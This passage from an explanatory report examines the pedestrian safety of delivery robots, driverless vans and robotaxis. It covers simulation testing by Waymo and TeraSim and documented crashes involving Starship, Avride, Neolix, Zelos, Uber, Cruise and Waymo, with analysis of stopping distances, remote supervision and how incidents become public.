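Even when a vehicle detects a person and predicts their path correctly, its software must still determine when and how hard to brake. Waymo's simulator accounts for computing delay by setting each software module's running time to the 95th percentile of its running times on the road. In one release, the ADS braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians instead of passing close by them, but simulated collisions in that group of tests increased. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes because the ADS still met its target.

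The last failure comes after the impact, when the vehicle should stay where it is. To do so, its software must register both the contact and the person's position. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes how, in the San Francisco crash, a side camera showed part of the trapped woman's legs, but the software did not recognise them and the car dragged her. Waymo's tests would not have exposed this failure, because they count contacts and estimate pedestrians' injuries from the speed of impact. A car that drove on over the person would score no worse than one that stopped. Testers could check for this failure directly, and fairly simply, by putting a dummy against or under the vehicle and checking that the vehicle does not move.

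### Two simulations with very different results

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in simulated traffic modelled on real driving. The simulator can insert dangerous events, such as a pedestrian running across the road against a red light. In about 6,000 simulated runs, Autoware crashed once every 240 miles. The paper puts the average human driver's rate at one crash every 540,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 2,000 times as often.

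The software was given perfect information about traffic lights and everything around it, so sensing errors can't explain the gap. The cause was how Autoware used that information, or how the simulated traffic behaved towards it. In one example, Autoware stopped for a car that had cut in, moved off again very slowly and was rear-ended. The figure covers all crashes, and Sun and colleagues do not give a separate rate for pedestrians. The human rate is also close to the rate of police-reported crashes in the United States, whereas a simulator can record every contact. The real gap is therefore probably smaller, though only a very large correction would close it.

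Waymo compared its automated driving system with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger, a standard no real person meets all the time. The model's reaction times come from human data. Braking and swerving to either side are each simulated, and the best result is used. In earlier reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% for the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

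The test set for San Francisco and Phoenix contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. In one, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as the model in every group of scenarios, on both collisions and likely serious injuries. An impact counted as a likely serious injury if it had a 10% chance of seriously injuring an adult pedestrian, or a 1.5% chance of seriously injuring a child. Waymo reported that its ADS passed. It also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies, to check that the simulator did not produce fewer collisions than the real car.

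The two studies tested different software and asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. Waymo's scenarios include errors in perception because they use recorded or simulated sensor data. But Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so they can't provide a crash rate. *TeraSim* can provide one if its traffic is realistic. The studies suggest that one ADS can be far more dangerous than another, so a delivery company can't use Waymo's result as evidence that its own van is safe. Neither study included a sidewalk robot.

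### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A delivery vehicle's safety case has to address each of the failures above within the vehicle's operating limits.

| Failure | Evidence the company should provide |
|---|---|
| Blind spot | Sensor coverage all around the body, including low down, and the harm the vehicle could do at its chosen speed if it detected nothing |
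| Missed person | Miss rates of the deployed sensors and software for children, wheelchair users and partly hidden people, by day, at night and in rain |
| Wrong class or path | Tests with people who turn, run or leave a crowd, and proof that the vehicle gives way to things it cannot classify |
| Late or wrong braking | Measured stopping distances on wet and dry surfaces, including computing delay |
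| Unnoticed contact | Tests with a dummy against and under the vehicle |

The company also has to show that its layers of protection don't all fail for the same reason. Kashani described Serve's sensors as slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in the next. Suppose that three sensors miss a glass pane only when the glass is clean and the light is flat, which happens in 1% of encounters, and that each sensor then misses it half the time. Because the same conditions impair all three, they would fail together once in 800 encounters (0.01 × 0.5³), and a fleet that passes thousands of shelters a day would soon hit one. If the company instead took each sensor's overall miss rate of 0.5% and assumed that the misses were independent, it would calculate that all three fail together once in 8 million encounters (0.005³).

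Test results can support such a case only for the conditions tested. Waymo's scenarios cover conflicts that another road user starts, so they do not cover a robot that drives into a stationary pane by its own mistake. They also leave out sensor failures, which the company examines by other methods. The San Francisco and Phoenix set was for roads with speed limits up to 30 mph (48 km/h), and the service did not operate in car parks in dense urban areas, where many deliveries begin or end.

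Waymo also chose the scenarios, built the simulator, set the pass mark and ran the tests itself. It explained its method in unusual detail but did not publish the number of collisions for the ADS or for the model driver, so outsiders can't tell by how much the ADS passed. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of rare dangerous situations and found that the problem is wider. Companies keep much of their method secret, and researchers have no shared benchmark for comparing systems. The review also lists the gap between simulation and reality as a limitation of the field.

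The hardest situations to test are those that nobody has thought of. Waymo checked its set of test scenarios against 419 events from road testing in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. The set had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25%), even though Waymo had years of driving data and crash records to draw on. Of those 106 events, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo was able to add the missing scenarios after simulated collisions because safety drivers had intervened on the road. A company that runs robots with nobody nearby may learn of a missing scenario only from a real crash, as Serve did at the bus shelter.

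## Injuries and complaints from delivery robots and driverless delivery vans

Crashes on the street can expose failures that no test scenario covered, if someone records them. For delivery robots and driverless vans, the records are mostly police files, company statements, lawsuits and bystander videos. These sources aren't equally reliable. A police officer who has watched the footage has less reason to slant the account than the company or the lawyer suing it, and news articles often mix all three accounts.

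### A robot that reversed into a pedestrian

One of the best documented injuries to a pedestrian happened at Arizona State University in Tempe on 22 September 2023. Van Buhler (2023), the campus officer who attended, wrote in the police report that a parking worker, Trudy Perez, was lying on the ground beside a car park with lower back pain and a fresh cut about 10 cm long near her left elbow. Perez told the officer that she had waited for a Starship robot to pass and then crossed behind it, and that it had reversed and knocked her down.

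Two security cameras had recorded the collision, and a police analyst described the footage in the same file. The robot moved forward about 4 feet (1.2 m) along the pavement at the car park's exit as a car tried to turn in, then stopped suddenly and backed up to where it had started. It stood still while another pedestrian passed in front of it, then set off again. Perez was almost completely behind it when it suddenly reversed, hit her and kept going as she fell on her back. It then drove forward several feet, reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground, and stopped before it reached her.

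The robot's first retreat made sense because it cleared the way for the car. But Van Buhler saw nothing in front of the robot when it reversed into Perez, and the report gives no cause. The software may have reacted to a vehicle that wasn't there, or a remote supervisor may have moved the robot. Starship's logs could probably show why it reversed. The robot's last stop suggests that it could detect a person behind it, but had not done so in time when Perez was stepping across.

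A remote supervisor could hardly have prevented the impact. If Perez was a metre away and the robot reversed at 1 m/s, the supervisor had one second to notice the movement on video and stop the robot.

The severity of Perez's injuries is still in dispute. She was 73 at the time and sued Starship in 2026. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), the lawsuit alleges a spinal fracture, and her lawyers say she has a lifelong impairment. The injuries can't be confirmed from the police report, because Perez declined an ambulance and planned to go to the campus medical centre instead. A fracture is plausible, because a fall releases far more energy than a robot of this size carries and older people's bones break more easily.

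### Robots in the path of traffic

A sidewalk robot can also injure people by getting in the way of a faster vehicle. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a robot that Starship operated for the delivery platform Bolt entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that several people were injured. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a summary of ERR's coverage, gives the city transport company's figure of up to nine. The injured were standing passengers who fell when the driver braked.

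Starship blamed confusing lights and signals, and its chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, according to *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

This may explain why the robot misread the signal, but not why it drove in front of a bus. The transport company said that the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. A careful pedestrian checks for traffic even when the light is green, and a robot with cameras and radar should be able to do the same. Either the robot did not check or its check failed. The Machine Record reports that Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The company also announced software changes, according to *Starship Technologies*, the AI Incident Database's public list of incidents involving the company.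 Avoiding the junction removes the risk at only one crossing, while the software changes could help everywhere. But even a robot that recognises traffic lights better would still be relying on the signal unless it also checks for vehicles.

News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) reports that Conor Shannon, a cyclist, broke his shoulder and injured his head in a collision with a robot made by Avride in Jersey City. A witness, Sarah Ahern, said that the robot pulled into the street in Shannon's path. Shannon hired a lawyer to sue Avride and Uber. Avride declined to discuss the crash because of the legal action, but said that its robots were programmed to follow traffic laws and safety regulations strictly. News 12 cites no police finding, so the account rests on the cyclist and one witness. The lawyer suggested that this might be the first reported serious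 injury from a delivery robot, but Perez's fracture, if confirmed, came more than two years earlier.

A sidewalk robot's low kinetic energy does little to protect people in crashes like these. An 80 kg cyclist riding at 20 km/h has about 1,200 J of kinetic energy, some 25 times as much as a Starship robot at full speed, and much of that energy can go into the fall. The danger to the bus passengers also came from the speed of their own vehicle. A slower robot would not necessarily have helped the cyclists or the passengers, because it would have spent longer in the road.

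Other collisions have been less serious. In April 2020, a delivery robot in Tallinn struck the right wheel of a turning bus, injuring no one. Two months later, a Starship robot hit the front bumper of a car waiting at traffic lights in Frisco, Texas. Robots have also become stuck on railway lines. A freight train ran over one in Oregon in 2022, and a train destroyed another in Florida in January 2026.

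### After the impact

After each of the three injuries, the robot eventually moved on. In Tempe, it waited for a while, then continued along the pavement, stopping and starting. A car entering the car park almost hit it. A passer-by went to help Perez. In Jersey City, Ahern stood in front of the robot, blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it continued.

The transport company in the Tallinn case says that the robot left before the police arrived, which might be an offence. Andrei Novikov, a member of the company's board, told ERR's Russian-language channel that the police would investigate why it had driven away after the collision. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a transport official who told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," and adds that the robot reportedly continued on its delivery route.

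Aaviksoo denied that the robot had fled. According to IT之家, it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes, then contacted its support team and moved off the road. The Machine Record reports that Starship's data showed the robot moving to a safe place beside the road and staying there for several minutes. The accounts differ on where the robot waited, but IT之家 was working from a foreign news report and may have lost a detail in translation.

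The transport company and Starship could both be right about the basic facts, since a robot that waited for ten minutes could still have left before the police came. They disagree mainly about whether it had done enough before leaving. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that a bus camera recorded the impact and the robot being pushed across the road. The police could compare that video with the robot's own data to establish when it moved and where it went. The Machine Record lists only press reports on the case, the latest from 8 November, and no document from a regulator or court.

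A rule that a robot must stay where it is after a collision would have worked in Tempe, where the robot was on a pavement, but in Tallinn it would have left an obstacle in the road at rush hour. Someone has to decide whether moving the robot is safer than leaving it, whether anyone needs an ambulance, and who should receive the operating company's details. These decisions can take minutes rather than fractions of a second, so a remote supervisor could make them if the robot reports the collision at once. If IT之家 has the order of events right, Starship's support team may not have become involved for about ten minutes.

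### Chinese vans that hit a car, took the wrong side and fell into a trench

Three crashes and failures of delivery vans in China attracted wide attention in the summer of 2026. None involved a pedestrian, but that is little evidence of whether other vans in a fleet of more than 55,000 have hurt pedestrians.

In Qingdao on 22 June, a Neolix van hit the back of a Tesla waiting at a traffic light and pushed it into a small truck. The crash damaged all three vehicles and injured the Tesla driver's head. In *无人送货车导致连续追尾，带出太多问题*, a commentary for the Chinese news site Guangming, 熊志 (2026) asked why a van with lidar had hit a car directly ahead of it. The company accepted full fault, but the commentary gives no technical cause.

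The missing cause of the crash matters for pedestrians. Detection software generally finds cars more easily than people, so if the van failed to detect a stationary car, it might well have missed a person in the same place. If it detected the car but its planning software or brakes failed, a pedestrian there would have been in the same danger.

The crash also exposed a gap in insurance. The company said it could not buy the compulsory insurance for ordinary motor vehicles, because the law was written for vehicles with drivers and it is unclear whether a driverless van counts as a motor vehicle. Qingdao instead required 5 million yuan of special operating insurance. In *无人车追尾事故敲响新业态治理警钟*, a commentary in *Beijing Youth Daily*, 孔德淇 (2026) reports that the company had only 3 million yuan of public liability cover, which is meant for enclosed, low-risk places such as business parks and shopping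 centres. The traffic police held the operating company fully responsible for the crash, but 孔德淇 argues that the insurer could lawfully refuse to pay after a serious accident on a city road.

熊志 mainly blames the law for lagging behind the technology, while 孔德淇 accuses the company of saving money on insurance and the local authorities of checking only the paperwork. Both explanations can be true, since the company could not buy the compulsory policy but also ran the van without the cover that the city had set as a condition. Either failure could leave an injured pedestrian to recover medical costs directly from the company, which is a weak guarantee of payment in an industry where some firms bid for work at prices below break-even.

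In Xi'an on 31 August, a driverless Zelos van signalled, pulled out and drove up the wrong side of the road, blocking a bus. The man who filmed it told The Beijing News that cars were queuing in the busy period at the end of the school day (*西安一无人配送车高峰期逆行挡停公交车*, 2026). Zelos's customer service said the next day that the company had switched the van off for adjustments, and that a problem with the route settings seemed to be the cause.

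A van on the wrong side of the road is particularly dangerous for someone crossing between queuing cars, who may look only in the direction from which traffic should come. Good pedestrian detection would reduce the danger but would not correct the route. Unlike a bus, the van had no driver to realise that the whole manoeuvre was wrong. A remote supervisor could have stopped it if the software had requested approval to leave its lane, but nothing would trigger that request if the software had classified the faulty route as correct.

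The third van drove into a trench at roadworks in Guangdong province and tipped onto its side. 快科技's *人工智能“踩大坑”！无人驾驶配送车一路直行* (2026) describes a video in which the van kept a steady speed and did not swerve. The account is based on that video, which a local resident posted on social media, not on an official investigation. The article attributes such accidents to outdated maps and to sensors that detect walls and barriers better than holes.

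Geometry makes holes difficult to detect. The near edge of a trench hides its floor, so a sensor can reach only the upper part of the far wall. The depth of wall it can reach is approximately

s = wh/d

where w is the width of the trench, h is the height of the sensor above the road and d is the distance from the sensor to the near edge. With a sensor 2 m high and 10 m away, a trench 1 m wide exposes only 20 cm of its far wall. A van travelling at 30 km/h needs about 9 m to stop on a dry road, even with a reaction time of half a second, so it would have to react to that narrow strip almost immediately. A trench 3 m wide would expose 60 cm. The article describes the Guangdong trench as wide, so geometry alone does not excuse the van. Had someone been working in the trench, the van could have fallen on them.

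### Blocked pavements

Robots can also make a pavement harder to use without hitting anyone. On 31 August 2026, a woman out running in Chicago filmed a group of Coco robots crowded together on the pavement. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco said an error had made several robots change routes at the same time as they left their station. The company apologised for the inconvenience. Snow has had a similar effect in Tallinn. NDTV described a video of delivery robots stalled along a snow-covered pavement there.

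In both cases, several robots had the same problem at once. Couriers on the same street would probably have spread out or found different ways around the snow. Robots in a fleet run the same software and may receive the same faulty instruction, so one mistake can fill a pavement with robots. Many remote supervisors then have to respond at once, which is when a company that assigns dozens of robots to each person is least able to help.

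A single robot can block a narrow pavement. If a robot 60 cm wide stops in the middle of a 1.5 m pavement, it leaves 45 cm on each side. Most adults can squeeze through by turning sideways, but a wheelchair user who needs about 90 cm cannot pass. If the robot stops against the wall or the kerb, it leaves exactly 90 cm, with no room for error. A wheelchair user who cannot pass may have to turn back to find a ramp down to the road, then travel among cars until the next ramp.

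Sidewalk robots usually stop when someone is in front of them, which prevents a collision but leaves the person to find a way around. A blind pedestrian may discover the robot only when their cane touches it, and then has to work out what it is, how wide it is and whether it is about to move. If the robot and the pedestrian each wait for the other to move, both could be stuck for some time. To stop safely, a robot therefore has to leave enough space for others to pass, and it needs to reverse or pull aside without creating the kind of danger that Perez encountered in Tempe.

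Street observation can record smaller adjustments, such as the detours pedestrians made around robots in Gehrke and colleagues' campus videos. Many pedestrians on a university campus are young and can step aside easily, but the same detour may be difficult for someone with a walking frame, a pushchair or a wheelchair. Videos also leave out people who have already stopped using a route because of the robots, so a pavement with few visible conflicts may still be inaccessible to some people.

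Surveys can also mislead, because people who say they feel comfortable around delivery robots may never have met one on a narrow pavement, and a small group who find them a serious obstacle may not show up in an average. A useful survey would have separate questions about encounters, near misses, detours and avoided journeys, and would include enough disabled and older people to report their answers separately.

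### The cases by type of failure

The same outcome can have several causes, so the table groups the main cases by what the machine did wrong.

| Failure | Cases | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed into a person | Tempe, 2023 | Police reviewed two videos but gave no cause |
| Misread a traffic signal | Tallinn, 2026 | Starship's explanation |
| Pulled out in front of a cyclist | Jersey City, 2026 | A named witness described the movement, but not its cause |
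| Failed to stop for a car or trench | Qingdao and Guangdong, 2026 | Police assigned responsibility in Qingdao; a social media video shows the Guangdong crash |
| Took an unsuitable route | Xi'an and Chicago, 2026 | Explanations from Zelos and Coco; Zelos's was preliminary |
| Became stuck | Oregon railway line, 2022; Tallinn pavement in snow | A database entry and a video |

The explanations for what happened in Tallinn, Xi'an and Chicago all come from the companies whose machines failed. These companies have the logs and understand the software, so their explanations may be correct, but they also have a reason to describe a failure as an unusual combination of circumstances. Aaviksoo called the Tallinn crash an exceptional situation, although night lighting and illuminated advertisements are ordinary in a city.

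The cases may also need different remedies. Better sensors might help a vehicle avoid a trench or read a signal correctly, but they would not fix a route that sends a van up the wrong side of the road. A remote supervisor might notice a wrong route or free a stuck robot, but would usually be too slow to stop a robot from reversing into someone close behind it.

### How cases reach the public

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened. The Tempe videos, for example, show that a Starship robot can reverse into a pedestrian. We cannot use them to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar events went unrecorded.

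Perez's injury became public partly because she was in too much pain to get up, so the police came. Cameras in the car park gave them independent footage, whereas Starship expected to need about 24 hours after its robots returned to retrieve its own. The police classified the report as information only, with no crime. A year later the news site 404 Media obtained the report through a public records request and published *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. The title refers to a Starship employee who asked for Perez's details so that the company could offer her its insurance information and discount codes. Someone who stumbled over a robot on an ordinary pavement and walked home with a bruise would probably leave no public record.

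Public databases have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database lists five incidents under Starship's name, including the Tempe and Tallinn injuries, the Frisco collision and the train incident in Oregon. It does not include the harmless Tallinn bus collision of 2020. It dates Perez's injury to 19 September 2024, the day the press reported it, although the entry's description correctly gives September 2023. Even a known incident may be hard to check, as in the Frisco case, where Starship reportedly refused to release the robot's video.

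Details can change as articles repeat one another. Wilkins wrote that the Arizona robot had allegedly rammed Perez repeatedly as she tried to get up, but the police analyst saw one impact and a second approach that stopped short. Wilkins also changed the transport company's "up to nine" injured bus passengers to "at least nine". Such errors make individual cases sound worse, but there is no reason to expect them to offset the missing reports that make the whole record look better.

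It is hard to estimate from the known cases how often delivery robots injure people, because some injuries may never become public. Starship had made about 10 million deliveries by April 2026. If the crashes in Tempe and Tallinn were the only ones that injured people, the rate would be about one per 5 million deliveries. If only one injury crash in ten became public, it would be one per 500,000, and if only one in a hundred did, one per 50,000. Near misses are even harder to count. Starship's robots make about 125,000 road crossings a day, so an error that occurred once in a million crossings would happen about every eight days, usually with no bus approaching and no witnesses.

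## Investigated crashes in which automated cars hit pedestrians

Investigators know far more about a few crashes of automated cars than about most robot incidents because they have had the cars' logs, which record what the software detected and how the car responded, often to a tenth of a second. The findings matter for delivery because a driverless van runs the same kind of automated driving system (ADS) on the same streets, and Waymo's cars have carried meals as well as passengers. The timings also make it possible to work out whether and when a human supervisor could have helped.

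### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crossing. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its ADS hit and killed her. A safety driver was sitting behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence from the car's data:

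| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between the two predictions |
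| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Predicted a collision and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h for most of this time and hit Herzberg at 63 km/h (39 mph).

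Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software could not determine this because it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object each time it changed her classification. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crossing. It could predict such a path only for someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company knew that people might cross in the middle of a block, because it trained its safety drivers to deal with them.

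Uber added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. When a hazard required harder braking than the ADS was allowed to use, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to act. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

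Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Based on the speeds in NTSB's data, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had started braking then, within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change as well, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an average adult's chance of a serious or fatal injury is 80% at 63 km/h, 68% at 56 km/h and 27% at 37 km/h.

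The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a lot before hitting it.

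The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and could probably have avoided her or hit her at a lower speed. The car came out of a bend 74 m from the point of impact and needed about 22 m to stop, which left about 2.6 seconds before the driver had to brake. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so some attentive drivers would have stopped in time. A driver who took 3 seconds would have reached the point of impact at about 43 km/h, and Herzberg might have got clear by then.

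A remote supervisor would have had a much harder task than someone in the car. People who visited the site at night could see well, and a police officer driving the same car spotted a stand-in for Herzberg from 194 m away. But in the recordings from two forward-facing cameras, Herzberg became visible only about 2 seconds before the impact. Someone watching similar video would have had about 0.8 seconds, including any delay on the data link, to recognise her and brake.

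Uber's managers had months to prevent the crash. Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet so that it could run more cars. It filmed its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash. Uber also had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

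The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, so Uber should have expected safety drivers' attention to lapse. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again, added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and limited speed to 25 mph (40 km/h). It also removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software classified Herzberg correctly, started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

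### San Francisco, 2023

In the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, the pedestrian was dragged after two impacts. A human driver could have prevented the dragging more easily than either impact. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise filed both reports with California's utilities commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

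At about 9:30 p.m., a woman walked into a crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at about 35 km/h, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car started braking 0.25 seconds before it reached her and hit her at 30 km/h (18.6 mph).

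To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. It considered a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds and a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, which add up to more than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. That comparison is slightly too strict on the driver, because a braking car takes longer to reach her. By Exponent's 0.78-second limit, a driver who saw the Nissan hit the woman had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. A quick driver might just have managed it, but most would not have.

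A cautious driver might also have slowed down earlier. The Cruise car's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, but it did not account for the danger of her standing in the road with another car heading towards her. A remote supervisor could have recognised that danger, but only by watching that particular Cruise car at that moment.

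The Cruise car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, but then drove on for about 6 m (20 feet), at up to 12 km/h, dragging the woman underneath. Its software had misjudged her position and wrongly recorded a collision with the side of the car. After a side collision, the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not classify its location as a suitable place to stop.

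The car stopped again because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said afterwards that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block to find somewhere to pull over. The woman was seriously injured but survived.

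Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Someone on board could therefore have prevented the dragging, even if not the impact. Remote staff had less chance to do so. Cruise's remote assistance team in Arizona received a report of the crash, and notes from an internal interview describe one member seeing the woman thrown onto the car and hearing "the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel couldn't check these accounts because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply.

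Seven seconds passed between the car's first stop and its last. A remote supervisor who took 3 seconds to understand the scene and press a stop button might have shortened the dragging but probably not prevented it. A more effective rule would keep the vehicle still after any suspected contact with a person until someone has checked the cameras. In this case, the side camera would have shown the woman's legs. The supervisor would have time to look properly, and the car would stay where it is even if it failed to call for help. The drawback, as in Tallinn, is that the vehicle would block the road.

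Cruise staff also made serious mistakes, even though they had more time to respond than the car's software did. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineering director told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had learned of this before the company briefed officials later that day. In the briefings, staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. They did not mention the dragging themselves, expecting officials to notice it and ask. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

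Notes from Cruise's preparation for its meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, record a company lawyer's view that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". NHTSA received the full video within hours of the meeting. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended at the impact. Cruise told them that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so after its leaders knew it was false. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had, as it later put it, "failed to disclose" the dragging.

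Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead them. It interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but none of the officials who attended the meetings. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm's conclusion about intent is therefore less well supported than the facts it took from Cruise's own messages.

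Those messages and interviews also show that Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until the cars could better detect people very close to them or underneath. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, had hours to decide and knew that the same software was still running in other cars. They decided that the evidence did not justify removing the fleet, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event.

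### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's notice opening its investigation (2026), the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school during the morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that the child stood up at once and walked to the pavement. Police initially reported no injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries.

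*Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa* (Hawkins, 2026) gives the car's speed before braking as 17 mph (27 km/h). Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) when it hit the child, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The 14 mph figure comes from the company's computer model of a human driver.

If both brake at 7 m/s², starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier would account for the gap between these impact speeds. This small difference in reaction time has a large effect on the child, because the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. Even 6 mph is close to the highest speed in Paez-Granados and Billard's crash tests, so the child could still have been badly hurt.

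Waymo's comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. But a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time, with parked vehicles hiding the pavement, might have gone more slowly. When the car hit the child at 6 mph, it had about an eighth of its original kinetic energy left, so it nearly stopped in time. With the same reaction and braking, a car going 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the child. Waymo may therefore be right about the emergency, but its comparison doesn't address whether the car should have been going that fast.

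NHTSA's inquiry covers this earlier question, including whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school. The agency opened it as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. It can close the evaluation or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) describes the inquiry as the second recent federal investigation of how Waymo's cars behave near children.

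Once the child appeared, neither a person at the wheel nor a remote supervisor was likely to brake sooner than the car did. But a person on board could have slowed down before any child ran out, on seeing the school, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars. A company operating a delivery fleet could set a lower speed near schools at certain hours, or route its vans around them, without anyone having to watch each trip.

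### Freeway closures, November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, which the agency called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one car also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Although the order covered only California, the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets, while its cars continued to use ordinary streets. Safety problems had already led it to pause freeway rides in California once that year.

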